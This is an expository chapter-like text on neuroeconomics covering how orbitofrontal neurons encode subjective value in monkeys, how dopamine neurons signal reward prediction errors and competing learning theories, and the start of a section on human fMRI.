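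In their review *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011) report that three variables explained the population's responses significantly better than the many others. These were offer value, described earlier, chosen value and chosen juice. *Chosen value* cells followed the value of whichever juice the monkey took. *Chosen juice* cells, which the 2006 paper called taste cells, fired at one level when the monkey took A and another when it took B. A cell encoding the value of apple juice responded the same way whether the apple juice was on the left or the right, and the firing of chosen value cells didn't depend on which way the monkey had to look. The parietal experiment had not separated value from location and eye movement in this way.

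A chooser needs the offer values before it decides, and it knows the chosen juice and its value only afterwards. The three groups of neurons therefore look like the input and output of a decision, which is one reason the finding attracted theorists.

### Value against amount of juice

We can use the relative value of 4.1 to predict how cells that encode different quantities would fire. Suppose that four cells each fire one extra spike per second for every unit of what they encode. The first encodes the value of the offer of A, the second the total number of drops offered, the third the value of the juice the monkey takes, and the fourth the number of drops it takes. The table gives each cell's extra spikes per second for four offers, assuming the monkey always takes the more valuable option.

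| Offer | Monkey takes | Value of the offer of A | Drops on offer | Value of the chosen juice | Drops chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 drops of A or 1 of B | A | 12.3 | 4 | 12.3 | 3 |
| 1 drop of A or 3 of B | A | 4.1 | 4 | 4.1 | 1 |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | B | 4.1 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 drop of A or 12 of B | B | 4.1 | 13 | 12 | 12 |

The offers in the top two rows both put four squares on the screen. A cell that encoded the number of squares would respond equally to them, while the offer value cell would respond three times as strongly to the first. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad used this pair to rule out the number of squares as an explanation for the cell's response. In the last three rows, the offer of A stays the same, and so does the offer value cell's response, although the total number of drops rises from 4 to 13.

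However, the value of the offer of A is always 4.1 times the number of drops of A. A cell that tracked the number of drops of A, whatever they were worth, would fit the same column after rescaling. A regression on one session with guaranteed amounts of juice can't separate the two. Taken alone, the offer value cells are therefore weaker evidence for subjective value than their name suggests.

Chosen value cells are stronger evidence. The monkey takes three drops of A in the top row and twelve drops of B in the bottom row. A chosen value cell responds almost equally to these choices, which are worth 12.3 and 12 drops of B, while a cell encoding the number of drops chosen responds four times as strongly to the second. The exchange rate of 4.1 comes from the monkey's choices, not from measuring the juice, so a cell whose responses follow that rate is encoding subjective value.

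Another approach is to change a juice's value without changing its amount. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021), monkeys chose between bundles of two juices that sated them to different degrees. As the monkeys drank, their choices shifted, and the responses of OFC neurons followed the change in value. An experiment with similar bundles, described in *Orbitofrontal cortex neurons* on Wolfram Schultz's website, varied the amounts of juice. Bundles that a monkey liked equally evoked similar responses despite containing different amounts. A bundle the monkey preferred evoked a stronger response even when the alternative contained more of one of the juices.

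Padoa-Schioppa and Cai list further experiments in which the value of an offer depended on something other than kind and amount, such as delay or physical effort. In one, by Watson and Platt, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and OFC neurons encoded the value that this trade implied. Results like these make it hard to defend the idea that the OFC only registers amounts of juice.

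### The same juice against a different alternative

When a monkey is offered only one pair of juices, a cell that fires more for A than for B might encode how much A is worth or merely that A is the better of the two. Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz reported evidence for the second possibility in 1999. Their monkeys preferred raisins to apple and apple to sweetened cereal. Each block of trials used only two of the foods, and a picture showed the monkey which one it would get for touching a lever. When the foods were raisin and apple, one OFC cell fired more while the monkey waited for raisin and hardly responded to apple. When they were apple and cereal, the same cell fired more for apple than for cereal.

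Such cells were common. Of 65 cells that distinguished between rewards, 40 changed their response to a food depending on the other food in the block. Of these, 27 fired more for whichever food the monkey preferred and 13 for whichever it liked less. The responses of the other 25 cells did not depend on the combination of foods.

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, studied the same question with three juices, offered in pairs that varied from trial to trial. Cells that encoded the value of one juice typically responded to it the same way regardless of the alternative, a property called menu invariance. They concluded that the cells encoded economic value rather than relative preference.

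Menu invariance bears on the transitivity condition in the utility theorem. A chooser who always picks the higher of two values, and whose values never depend on the menu, must choose transitively. Suppose that a chooser takes A over B, B over C and C over A. Fixed values can't produce these choices, because A would have to be worth more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. The value of at least one good must change with the alternative. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) explains the finding with a restaurant menu on which a menu-invariant neuron would respond to steak in the same way whether the alternative was salmon or lobster.

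The Gazette adds that individual neurons might encode transitivity, which goes too far because transitivity is a property of a set of choices. A menu-invariant cell is compatible with transitive choice and may help explain it, but an animal could also choose transitively with values that shift from menu to menu, as long as they never shift enough to reverse a preference. Economists can also design options that lead people to make systematically intransitive choices, and Padoa-Schioppa and Cai thought it worth testing whether menu invariance would hold in those cases.

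### Range adaptation

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai use range adaptation to reconcile the apple and juice results, which look contradictory. As described earlier, range adaptation makes a cell's sensitivity depend on the range of values on offer. Cells need some such adjustment because values vary enormously, and the same person may choose between ice creams in the morning and between cars in the afternoon. If a cell used one fixed slope for both, either it would need impossibly high firing rates for the cars or it would respond almost identically to all the ice creams.

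Two laboratories found that OFC cells do adapt. They adapted partly from one trial to the next, but full adaptation seemed to take at least 10 to 20 trials. The timing matters because Tremblay and Schultz used one pair of foods for a whole block, long enough for the cells to adapt to it, whereas Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed their pairs from trial to trial.

Suppose the raisin is worth 3, the apple 2 and the cereal 1, and a cell scales its firing to the range of values that have recently been available. The apple is then at the bottom of the range in a block of raisin and apple trials (2 to 3) and at the top in a block of apple and cereal trials (1 to 2). If the two pairs are mixed within a block, the range is 1 to 3 throughout, the apple stays in the middle, and the cell's response to it looks menu invariant.

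On this reading, the cells in both experiments encode how large a value is, on a scale that stretches and shrinks. Tremblay and Schultz's data fit that interpretation but can't confirm it, because each block had only two foods and a cell that encoded only their rank would behave in the same way. The juice experiments are more informative because they use several amounts, and firing rises in roughly equal steps as the amount grows.

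*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* uses a numerical example to show how range adaptation creates a problem for choice. Suppose that offers of A run from 0 to 2 drops, offers of B run from 0 to 5, and the brain chooses by comparing the firing of A cells with that of B cells. One drop of A drives the A cells to half of their range, and 2.5 drops of B do the same for the B cells, so the monkey should be indifferent between these offers. If the offers of B now run up to 10 drops, the B cells adapt and it takes 5 drops to drive them to half of their range, so the relative value of A should double to 5. Under this scheme, an experimenter could move the monkey's indifference point anywhere by changing the largest offer.

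The researchers tested this in 220 sessions by halving or doubling the range of one of the juices between two blocks of trials. If nothing corrected for the adaptation, the relative value in one block should have been about twice that in the other. The average ratio was 1.006, so the monkeys' preferences hardly moved. Something later in the circuit must undo the effect. The researchers proposed that the connections from the offer value cells to the next group of neurons strengthen or weaken in proportion to the range.

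Range adaptation complicates the common currency hypothesis. Each group of offer value cells adapts to the range of values offered for its own juice, so equally valuable offers of juice A and juice B can evoke quite different firing rates in the cells that encode them. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai also report that the cells' range of firing rates did not depend on whether they encoded the preferred juice. If the brain puts juices on one scale before comparing them, the conversion must depend on something besides the firing of these cells.

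Adaptation improves choices even though the circuit undoes it. Monkeys sometimes take the less valuable juice because neurons are noisy. When a cell uses its whole firing range for the offers that actually occur, each extra drop of juice changes its firing by more, so noise hides fewer differences between offers. The researchers prove that, when responses are linear, adapting to the range of offers gives the animal the highest average payoff, even after the correction.

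The linear responses are harder to explain. In one session of 247 trials, the offer of A was a single drop in 68% of trials and two or three drops in only 16%. A cell designed to transmit as much information as possible about the offers would use most of its range to distinguish no juice from one drop, and very little to distinguish two drops from three. Many sensory neurons adapt this way, but across the population, the OFC cells' responses stayed close to linear. The response curves that would have maximized the monkeys' payoff were not straight either, although adapting to the range increased the payoff more than staying linear reduced it.

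Expected-utility theory is consistent with range adaptation, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, but does not predict it. Researchers found the effect by recording from neurons.

### Limits of the juice experiments

The juice design shows that, in a trained animal choosing between a few goods, the firing of certain cells varies with a quantity the experimenter defined from the choices, and it rules out place, eye movement and the number of squares as explanations. It does not test whether those cells affect the choice, which Ballesta and colleagues have tested by stimulating the OFC.

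In the 2006 analysis, offer value, chosen value and taste explained the neurons' responses better than the difference between the two offer values did. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options one after the other and found that many OFC neurons encoded the value difference when the second appeared (*Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*). Which variable best explains the responses can therefore depend on how the experimenter presents the choice.

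The theory researchers start from also affects which variables they test. In expected-utility theory, the curve of the utility function accounts for a person's attitude to risk, so the brain needs no separate signal for it. In the mean–variance approach used in finance, a chooser considers the average outcome and its spread separately. O'Neill and Schultz (2015), in *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex*, reviewed their experiments with pictures that promised juice. Some pictures promised the same average amount with different spreads, and others promised different amounts with no risk. Of 126 cells that responded to the pictures, 42 followed value, 16 followed risk, and only 7 followed both. A task with only guaranteed juice could not have revealed the risk cells.

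The same data allowed a test of salience, another alternative to value. Salience is how much an event matters to the animal, whether it is good or bad. Both risk and value made the pictures more salient, so a cell that encodes salience should have responded to both. Most of the cells did not, though salience could still explain the seven that did.

It is also uncertain whether the three variables correspond to three kinds of cell. In *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) analyzed the activity of many cells together and found separate patterns for value and for choice. Such patterns can exist even if most individual cells carry a mixture of the two.

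The cells are not dedicated to particular goods. When researchers at Washington University in St. Louis gave monkeys a new pair of juices partway through a session, neurons that had encoded the value of a juice in the old pair then encoded the value of one in the new pair. This makes it more plausible that the code extends to many goods, though monkeys in these experiments still choose between only two at a time, after long training. In mice, Kuwabara and colleagues found the same three groups of cells, but the values they encoded were attached to places rather than to goods, as they are in monkeys.

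Padoa-Schioppa and Cai went further and proposed that the primary function of the OFC is to compute the identity and subjective value of goods. In an experiment by Tsujimoto and colleagues, however, monkeys had to look left or right according to a rule, and some OFC cells fired differently depending on which target the monkey had picked. This looks like a signal for place or movement, which the value account says the OFC lacks. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai replied that the targets differed only in location, so the cells may have encoded the identity of the chosen target, much as chosen juice cells encode the identity of the chosen juice.

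The reply is reasonable, but if a cell that distinguishes left from right can count as encoding a good's identity, fewer results can count against the hypothesis. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* treats the claim that the OFC encodes value as one theory of the region. A rival theory holds that the OFC represents the task state, the situation the animal takes itself to be in.

### Recordings from 2025 and 2026

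Perkins and Rich's finding that OFC cells follow single attributes is the most direct challenge to the usual interpretation. Hayden (2025) argues in *Compare first, evaluate later* that it reverses the standard model. Since the field began, most neuroeconomists have held that the brain first combines each option's attributes into one value and then compares the options. In Hayden's reading of the new data, the OFC compares options before it evaluates them, so someone choosing between a cupcake and a pear would compare their taste and their healthiness separately before reaching an overall value for either.

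The juice task was not designed to decide between these accounts. Each offer was a group of squares whose colour showed the kind of juice and whose number showed the amount, so the monkey's gaze could not reveal which attribute it was considering. Chosen value cells combine the two attributes, but chosen value is defined by the option the monkey takes, so these cells can't show whether combining or comparing came first. That evidence would have to come from offer value cells, and in a session with two juices their firing is hard to distinguish from a code for the amount of one juice. The combined value of the bundles is harder to explain on Hayden's account, unless it too emerges from a comparison.

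Other recent work supports the older account. Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026), in *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, took the continuity condition directly from expected-utility theory. Given three ranked gambles, there should be some probability p at which a chooser is indifferent between the middle gamble M and a mixture that yields the best gamble, H, with probability p and the worst, L, otherwise. At that point

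u(M) = p u(H) + (1 − p) u(L).

If a monkey is indifferent at p = 0.6, the value of the middle gamble is 60% of the way from the worst to the best. Monkeys' choices fitted the axiom. The researchers then recorded from the amygdala in a task that required no choice. As the theory predicted, neurons there responded equally to cues for probability and amount when the monkeys' choices had shown the options to be equally good. The amygdala is outside the OFC, so this is further evidence that value signals are not confined to one region.

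Livi, Zhang and colleagues had earlier reported that neurons in different layers of the mouse orbitofrontal cortex represented different decision variables, and that the deeper layer 5 was the likely site of the comparison between values. That analysis assigned each neuron a single variable. In a preprint, *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (2026), they reanalysed the recordings with a form of regression that allows several variables per neuron and drops those that add little. The differences between layers did not depend on the original assumption, but it remains unclear whether neurons really fall into groups with one variable each.

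Modellers still build on the three groups of neurons. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, published in 2026, starts from offer value, chosen value and chosen good neurons, along with menu invariance, and looks for a circuit that could produce a choice from them. If Perkins and Rich are right about what OFC neurons encode while the monkey is still deciding, the circuit's inputs would instead have to be the values of single attributes and where the animal is looking.

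## Recordings from dopamine neurons during learning

The monkeys in the juice experiments already knew what each colour meant. To test learning theory, physiologists had to record neurons while an animal was still learning what predicted reward, or surprise a trained animal. They did most of this work on the dopamine neurons of the midbrain, and they had seen the main pattern of firing before anyone explained it as a prediction error.

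### The discovery, 1986 to 1998

Wolfram Schultz began recording from monkeys' dopamine neurons in the 1980s at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland. Parkinson's disease kills these neurons and makes movement difficult, so he studied them in moving monkeys. In 1986 he reported that the neurons responded to stimuli that triggered a monkey's movements. He then recorded during learning with Tomas Ljungberg and Paul Apicella. In 1992 they reported that the neurons at first fired when the monkey received juice, but after a stimulus had been paired with juice many times, they fired at the stimulus. Novel or intense stimuli also activated the neurons, and their firing usually dipped afterwards.

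In 1994 Jacques Mirenowicz and Schultz reported that unexpected juice activated monkeys' dopamine neurons, but juice had little effect when a learned stimulus let the monkeys predict it.

Meanwhile, in 1996, Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terrence Sejnowski published a model in which dopamine neurons broadcast a temporal-difference error, and in 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared the recordings with the theory. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons showed the bursts, dips and lack of response described earlier, which correspond to the errors of 1, −1 and 0 in the worked trial.

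The theory also predicts when errors should occur, and *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998) tested this while monkeys learned which pictures led to juice. The response to juice shrank as their performance improved. When juice came late, firing dipped at the usual time and rose when the juice arrived. When it came early, firing rose at once and did not dip at the usual time. The simplest temporal-difference model wrongly predicts a dip there, because early juice does not cancel its prediction of juice at the usual time. A model can avoid this mistake if the arrival of juice changes the task state, so that it no longer predicts juice at that time.

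The method in the worked trial also predicts that the error moves back in steps from the juice, through the delay, to the light. Recordings in rats instead showed a response growing at the cue while the response at the reward faded. A variant of the method explains this with *eligibility traces*, a fading memory of recent events that lets one error update all of them together. The light then gains value on the first trial, so the error doesn't need to move through the delay. In 2022, however, Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues did see a gradual backward shift in mice. Both results fit some version of temporal-difference learning, so they help distinguish between versions more than they test the theory as a whole.

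The basic finding has held up well. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* cites two dozen publications for it in monkeys alone, although many of them come from Schultz's group. The proportion of neurons that show it varies. In *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, only 13 of 44 reward-responsive neurons in normal rats changed their firing significantly when reward was unexpectedly good, and 7 did so when an expected reward was missing. The average across the cells still changed in the predicted direction in both cases.

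### Blocking

The early recordings left open a simpler explanation, that a stimulus comes to activate dopamine neurons just because juice has often followed it, with no error involved. Psychologists already had a way to tell these explanations apart. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin found that if a rat has learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns little about a second cue presented alongside the first, an effect called *blocking*. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with a rule that adds up the predictions from all the cues present, compares the total with the outcome, and changes each cue's prediction in proportion to the error.

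Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz (2001), in *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory*, used this design with monkeys. Juice followed picture A but not picture B. They then added picture X to A and picture Y to B, and gave juice equally often after both pairs. Finally, they showed X and Y alone.

If juice is worth 1, A already predicts 1. When juice follows A and X, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so X gains no value. When juice first follows B and Y, the error is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1. B and Y then gain value until they predict the juice together, at 0.5 each if they gain equally. X and Y have been paired with juice equally often, but only Y should predict it.

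The monkeys behaved accordingly, licking the juice spout for a median of 323 milliseconds when Y appeared alone and 0 when X did. They looked at X, so they hadn't missed it. Of the 85 neurons tested, 39 responded to Y but not to X, and none responded only to X. The table compares the predicted errors with the responses around the time when juice arrived or should have arrived.

| Event | Predicted error | Neurons that responded |
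|---|---|---|
| Juice after B, which normally brings none | +1 | 11 of 13 fired more |
| No juice after A | −1 | 8 of 10 fired less |
| Juice after A and X, early in joint training | 0 | 9 of 38 fired more |
| Juice after B and Y, early in joint training | up to +1 | 19 of 38 fired more |
| No juice after X alone | 0 | 1 of 85 fired less |
| No juice after Y alone | −0.5 | 30 of 85 fired less |
| Juice after X alone | +1 | 3 of 3 fired more |

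The direction is right in every row, though half of the neurons did not respond to the surprising juice after B and Y. Sixteen neurons responded to both X and Y, ten of them about equally. Waelti and colleagues attribute this to generalization, in which a neuron responds to a picture because it resembles one that predicts juice. Thirteen of the 16 had also responded to B before juice ever followed it, which supports this explanation.

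The number of pairings cannot explain these results. The Rescorla-Wagner rule and temporal-difference learning, which extends that rule to moments within a trial, both can, so the blocking test does not distinguish between them.

### Probability and amount

If a picture predicts juice worth 1 with probability p, the prediction error should be p when the picture appears, 1 − p when juice follows, and −p when it doesn't. In 2003 Christopher Fiorillo, Philippe Tobler and Schultz tested this with pictures that signalled probabilities from 0 to 1. As predicted, the neurons responded more to the picture and less to the juice as the probability of juice rose.

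They also found that firing climbed slowly between the picture and the juice, which the theory had not predicted. It climbed most when the probability of juice was one half, and they took this as a separate signal of uncertainty. Yael Niv, Michael Duff and Dayan replied in 2005 that averaging across trials could produce the same climb. While the animal keeps updating its estimates, prediction errors travel back through the delay on individual trials, some positive and some negative. If the neurons can raise their firing much further than they can lower it, the average of equal and opposite errors is positive. Both accounts predict the largest climb at one half, where the outcome varies most. Researchers would have to look at single trials to distinguish them, since a true uncertainty signal should climb on each one.

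Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, measured what the neurons compute without choosing a learning rule in advance. Monkeys had to look at a target at the right moment. They could find that moment only by trial and error, and it shifted without warning about every 100 trials. Waiting longer within the rewarded period earned more water, but waiting too long earned none. These rules kept the rewards varying. Bayer and Glimcher then fitted the firing after each outcome as a weighted sum of the present reward and the ten before it.

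The theory predicts what the weights should be. If the animal updates its estimate by a fraction α of each error, the error on trial t is

R(t) − αR(t−1) − α(1−α)R(t−2) − α(1−α)²R(t−3) − …

With α = 0.5, the weights begin 1, −0.5, −0.25, −0.125. A neuron that signalled only reward would have a positive first weight and zeros after it. The fitted weights had the predicted form, with a large positive weight for the present reward and negative weights that faded over the previous six or seven rewards. Reward history significantly affected 44 of 50 neurons, and on average the fit explained 29% of the variation in a neuron's firing. Caplin and Dean's objection to assuming a learning rule applies only in part, because the regression estimated the weights freely. The analysis still depends on the assumption that reward is proportional to volume.

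The fit failed for disappointing outcomes. When the reward fell well below the recent average, the neurons fired at 0 spikes per second however large the shortfall was. Their normal rate was about 5 spikes per second, so a typical cell fires less than once in a 150-millisecond window and has almost no room to lower its rate further for larger shortfalls. Bayer and Glimcher suggested that another system might carry negative errors. Alternatively, the size of a negative error may determine how long the pause in firing lasts, which is why *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* recommends measuring the whole pause. Measurements of dopamine concentration in rats have since shown positive and negative errors with similar precision.

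Bayer and Glimcher identified dopamine neurons partly by their response to unpredicted fluid, so their sample could not show how many dopamine neurons lack that response. Their monkeys also made little use of the signal, since the neurons' error on one trial did not predict how the animal changed its timing on the next. The monkeys adjusted most after unrewarded trials, when the neurons carried the least information about past rewards. A brain can evidently keep computing a prediction error that has little influence on the animal's next action.

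### Utility instead of millilitres

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz measured reward by two monkeys' utility curves instead of assuming that it was proportional to juice volume. The curves were steepest for middling amounts of juice. They built each curve in steps from the monkey's choices. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml for certain and an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml, so if those extremes have utilities 0 and 1, 0.76 ml has utility 0.5. New gambles pairing 0.76 ml with each extreme gave the amounts with utilities 0.25 and 0.75, and further gambles added more points. The finished curves predicted how the monkeys valued 12 gambles that had not been used to build them.

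Stauffer and colleagues then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys saw cues for three gambles and made no choice. The gambles paid 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml, with both amounts equally likely, so winning the larger amount always brought 0.15 ml more than the gamble's average. A neuron that signalled errors in volume would respond equally to all three wins. If its response followed a curve that only flattens, it would respond most to a win in the smallest gamble. The measured curve is steepest at the middle gamble and so predicts the largest response there. Relative to the neurons' normal variation, the response to the middle win was about twice as large as the others.

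The prediction came from choices the monkeys had made elsewhere, and few other variables would produce its unusual shape by accident. Responses to 12 sizes of unpredicted juice reward also followed each monkey's utility curve. The negative errors again did not match the prediction, since responses to the three losses did not differ reliably across the population. The neurons did not rescale their responses to fit each gamble. Full adaptation of the type seen in the orbitofrontal cortex would have produced similar responses to the three wins.

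Stauffer and colleagues fed the recorded responses into a temporal-difference model as its rewards. The model learned a higher value for the riskier of two gambles with the same average volume, and the monkeys also preferred that gamble. The recorded signal is therefore enough for a model to learn an economic preference, though a simulation cannot show that the monkeys learn theirs this way. In the auction task of Hill and colleagues, dopamine responses followed a monkey's changing bids for the same amount, and were also similar when it made similar bids for different amounts.

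### Neurons that expect different amounts

Classical temporal-difference learning has one estimate of value and one error, so variation among neurons counts as noise. By 2017, machine learning researchers had developed *distributional reinforcement learning*, which estimates the whole range of rewards that might follow instead of only the average. In one version, each unit uses a learning rate α⁺ for positive errors and a different rate α⁻ for negative ones.

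Suppose that a cue leads to 10 drops or none, equally often. A unit's estimate V stops changing on average when the increases balance the decreases, that is, when α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, so

V = 10α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻).

A unit that learns equally fast from positive and negative errors settles on the average, 5 drops. An optimistic unit, which learns three times faster from positive errors, settles on 7.5, and a pessimistic unit, which learns three times faster from negative errors, settles on 2.5. If 6 drops arrive, the pessimistic unit has an error of +3.5 and the optimistic unit −1.5. The theory therefore predicts that the same reward will make some dopamine neurons fire more and others less. It also predicts that cells that respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones will need a larger reward before they fire above their normal rate.

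Will Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind looked for this in 2020 with Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, using recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. Neurons differed consistently in the amount at which their firing switched from below normal to above normal, and this amount was correlated with the steepness of each neuron's responses, as predicted. Four years earlier, members of Uchida's laboratory had argued that dopamine neurons share a common response function. The new algorithm gave researchers a reason to look again at differences between neurons that averaging would hide.

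*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) extends the finding to single neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys. Neurons that predicted higher values also responded more to positive errors, and the neurons differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises. The difference in learning is stronger evidence, because a fixed difference in sensitivity could produce the other result. It is unclear how the brain would store the different estimates. In one model in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (2025), two groups of cells in the striatum hold separate values but learn from one shared error, and each group has its own pair of learning rates.

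Dopamine neurons also differ in ways that no distribution of rewards explains. Dudhabhate and Costa describe some cells whose activity follows movement or recent reward history during complex tasks, and others, projecting to different regions, whose activity does not resemble a reward prediction error. They locate the clearest prediction errors in the neurons that project from the ventral tegmental area to the ventral striatum.

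### Errors about things other than reward

Even in dopamine neurons, the signal reflects more than cached value. In *sensory preconditioning*, a rat first hears a tone followed by a click, with no reward, then learns that the click brings food, and finally hears the tone alone. A simple temporal-difference learner gives the tone no value, because the click was worth nothing when it followed the tone. But Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that rat dopamine neurons responded to cues whose value the animal could only have inferred, and that the same neurons also signalled ordinary reward errors.

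Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured dopamine release in the striatum during all the stages. In the first stage, when nothing had any value, dopamine already followed errors in predicting the neutral cue. This finding is a serious problem for a theory in which the error concerns reward alone. It still fits the idea of a prediction error, but one that covers more than reward.

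Another difficulty is a slow rise in dopamine, first reported in 2013, as an animal approaches a reward that it fully expects. Classical temporal-difference learning predicts no error along the way, as in the delay of the worked trial. Samuel Gershman showed in 2014 that the error becomes positive if the animal represents distance in a way that makes its estimate of value climb more steeply near the goal than discounting requires. Other researchers interpret the rise as motivation or as value itself. Because the theory can fit the rise by assuming such a representation, the rise is weak evidence for or against it.

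*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) proposes a different error for a different part of the striatum. An *action prediction error* is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly that action was expected in that situation. If a mouse turns left after a sound, and it turns left after that sound half of the time, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it turns left after that sound 95% of the time, the error is 0.05. The calculation doesn't include reward. A system that learns from this error becomes more likely to repeat whatever it usually does.

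The mice in their experiment heard a cloud of tones and went to a left or right port, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. The researchers measured dopamine in the ventral striatum and the tail (rear) of the striatum, using a protein that fluoresces when dopamine binds to it. In the tail, dopamine rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, even in an open arena with no task.

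Movement alone could explain that, so the useful evidence is how the signal changed. In the tail, it shrank as the mice learned, and it was smaller when a mouse had made the same choice in response to the same sound before. Changes in speed and turning angle did not account for the decline. In the ventral striatum, the response to the sound grew with learning and was larger after a correct repetition. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the turn was the same but the sound no longer predicted it. The response in the tail increased, and the response to the cue in the ventral striatum fell. An unexpectedly large or small reward changed dopamine in the ventral striatum but had no significant effect in the tail.

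These contrasts are clear, though each rests on six to ten mice. The researchers also excluded eight mice whose recordings showed reward responses, on the ground that the optical fibre had missed the tail, and checked the fibre positions by microscopy in six of them. Excluding recordings with reward responses makes it easier to conclude that the region has none. Dopamine in the tail also responded to threats in the same animals, which an action error doesn't explain. The researchers suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the action-error and threat signals.

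Greenstreet and colleagues do not claim that this signal replaces the reward prediction error. In their computer model, a system that used only action errors never learned the task, because it kept repeating random choices. A system that used only reward errors learned it, and one that used both learned faster. Once the reward system had made the right choice common, the action system strengthened it as a habit and eventually took over. If animals learn this way, the part of the brain controlling a behaviour would not represent the goal that the behaviour serves.

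### Looking back from the reward

A more radical alternative is that dopamine may not signal a reward prediction error at all. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that animals learn causes by looking back. When something important happens, the animal learns which cues came before it more often than chance, and dopamine marks the event as one whose causes are worth learning. Suppose that a tone sounds 100 times a day, and food follows it 10 times and never comes without it. The tone predicts food only 10% of the time, but an animal looking back would find that a tone preceded every meal.

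Mice that were new to the experiment received drops of sugar water at unpredictable times. Under temporal-difference learning, the dopamine response to the drops should start strong, then stay level or weaken as the mouse comes to expect rewards in that place. Under the retrospective model, the response should grow with experience, and it did. A defender of temporal-difference learning could reply that a new mouse also has to learn what the sounds and sensations of delivery mean, so these themselves become cues.

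*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that the learning rate per trial in mice was proportional to the time between rewards. If one mouse gets a pairing of cue and reward every minute for an hour and another gets one every ten minutes, the second has a tenth of the trials but learns about ten times as much from each, so the two learn roughly the same amount overall. Dopamine responses followed the same rule. Standard models assume instead that more pairings in a fixed time produce more learning. A temporal-difference model could reproduce the result if its learning rate were set to grow with the interval, but the theory doesn't require that.

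In *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) also treat timing as central, but they measure how much information a cue gives the animal about when reward will come. If rewards arrive every 100 seconds on average and a cue means the next one is 10 seconds away, the cue shortens the expected wait tenfold and so provides log₂(10), or about 3.3, bits. Multiplying both times by the same factor leaves the information unchanged. The researchers found that this quantity predicted behaviour and that dopamine release at cues reflected it.

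Extinction provides another test of temporal-difference learning. In the usual procedure, the experimenter presents the cue without the reward until the animal stops responding. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) reports that this suppresses the behaviour but leaves the memory intact. Only giving rewards without the cue erased the association, and the erasure depended on dopamine release at the reward. This is nearly the reverse of what simple temporal-difference learning predicts, because in that theory a cue cannot lose value while it is absent.

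The best evidence against the retrospective model comes from work on *contingency*, the degree to which an outcome depends on a cue. In a 2025 study, Lechen Qian, Uchida, Gershman and colleagues gave mice extra rewards between trials. When no cue preceded the extra rewards, the mice licked less at the original odour and their dopamine responses to it fell. When a second odour preceded the extra rewards, neither changed. Under the retrospective model, both treatments should weaken responses to the original odour, because in both it precedes a smaller share of the rewards. The textbook measure of contingency, the chance of reward with the cue minus the chance without it, fails for a similar reason.

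Temporal-difference learning can explain both results if the time between trials, or background, counts as a state with its own value. Without discounting, the error at the odour is the value of the odour minus the value of the background. If the odour is worth 1 and the background 0, the error is 1. Unannounced rewards might raise the background's value to 0.6, which reduces the error to 0.4. If a second odour precedes the extra rewards, that odour gains their value, the background stays near 0, and the response to the first odour remains.

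This reply depends on choosing the right states, and a theorist who can choose them freely can explain many results. Qian and colleagues partly answered this objection by training recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one moment to the next, to reduce temporal-difference errors on the task. The networks developed states like those in the researchers' best hand-built model. The extra-reward experiment counts strongly against the published retrospective model, while the effects of spacing and of rewards without cues count against the standard forms of temporal-difference learning. No one has yet shown that a single model accounts for all these results.

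Many of these experiments use licking to measure what an animal has learned, assuming that it licks in proportion to the value it expects. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from some of the same researchers, argues that bursts of dopamine also affect the response to a cue directly. If so, the dopamine signal partly causes the licking, and agreement between the two is weaker evidence that the signal follows what the animal has learned.

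## Brain imaging in people

Physiologists can seldom put electrodes into people's brains, so most of the human evidence on value and prediction error comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). A scanner covers the whole brain about every two seconds, without surgery. People can also choose among options that would be meaningless to a monkey, such as $40 in a month. But the scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which are only indirectly linked to the firing of neurons.

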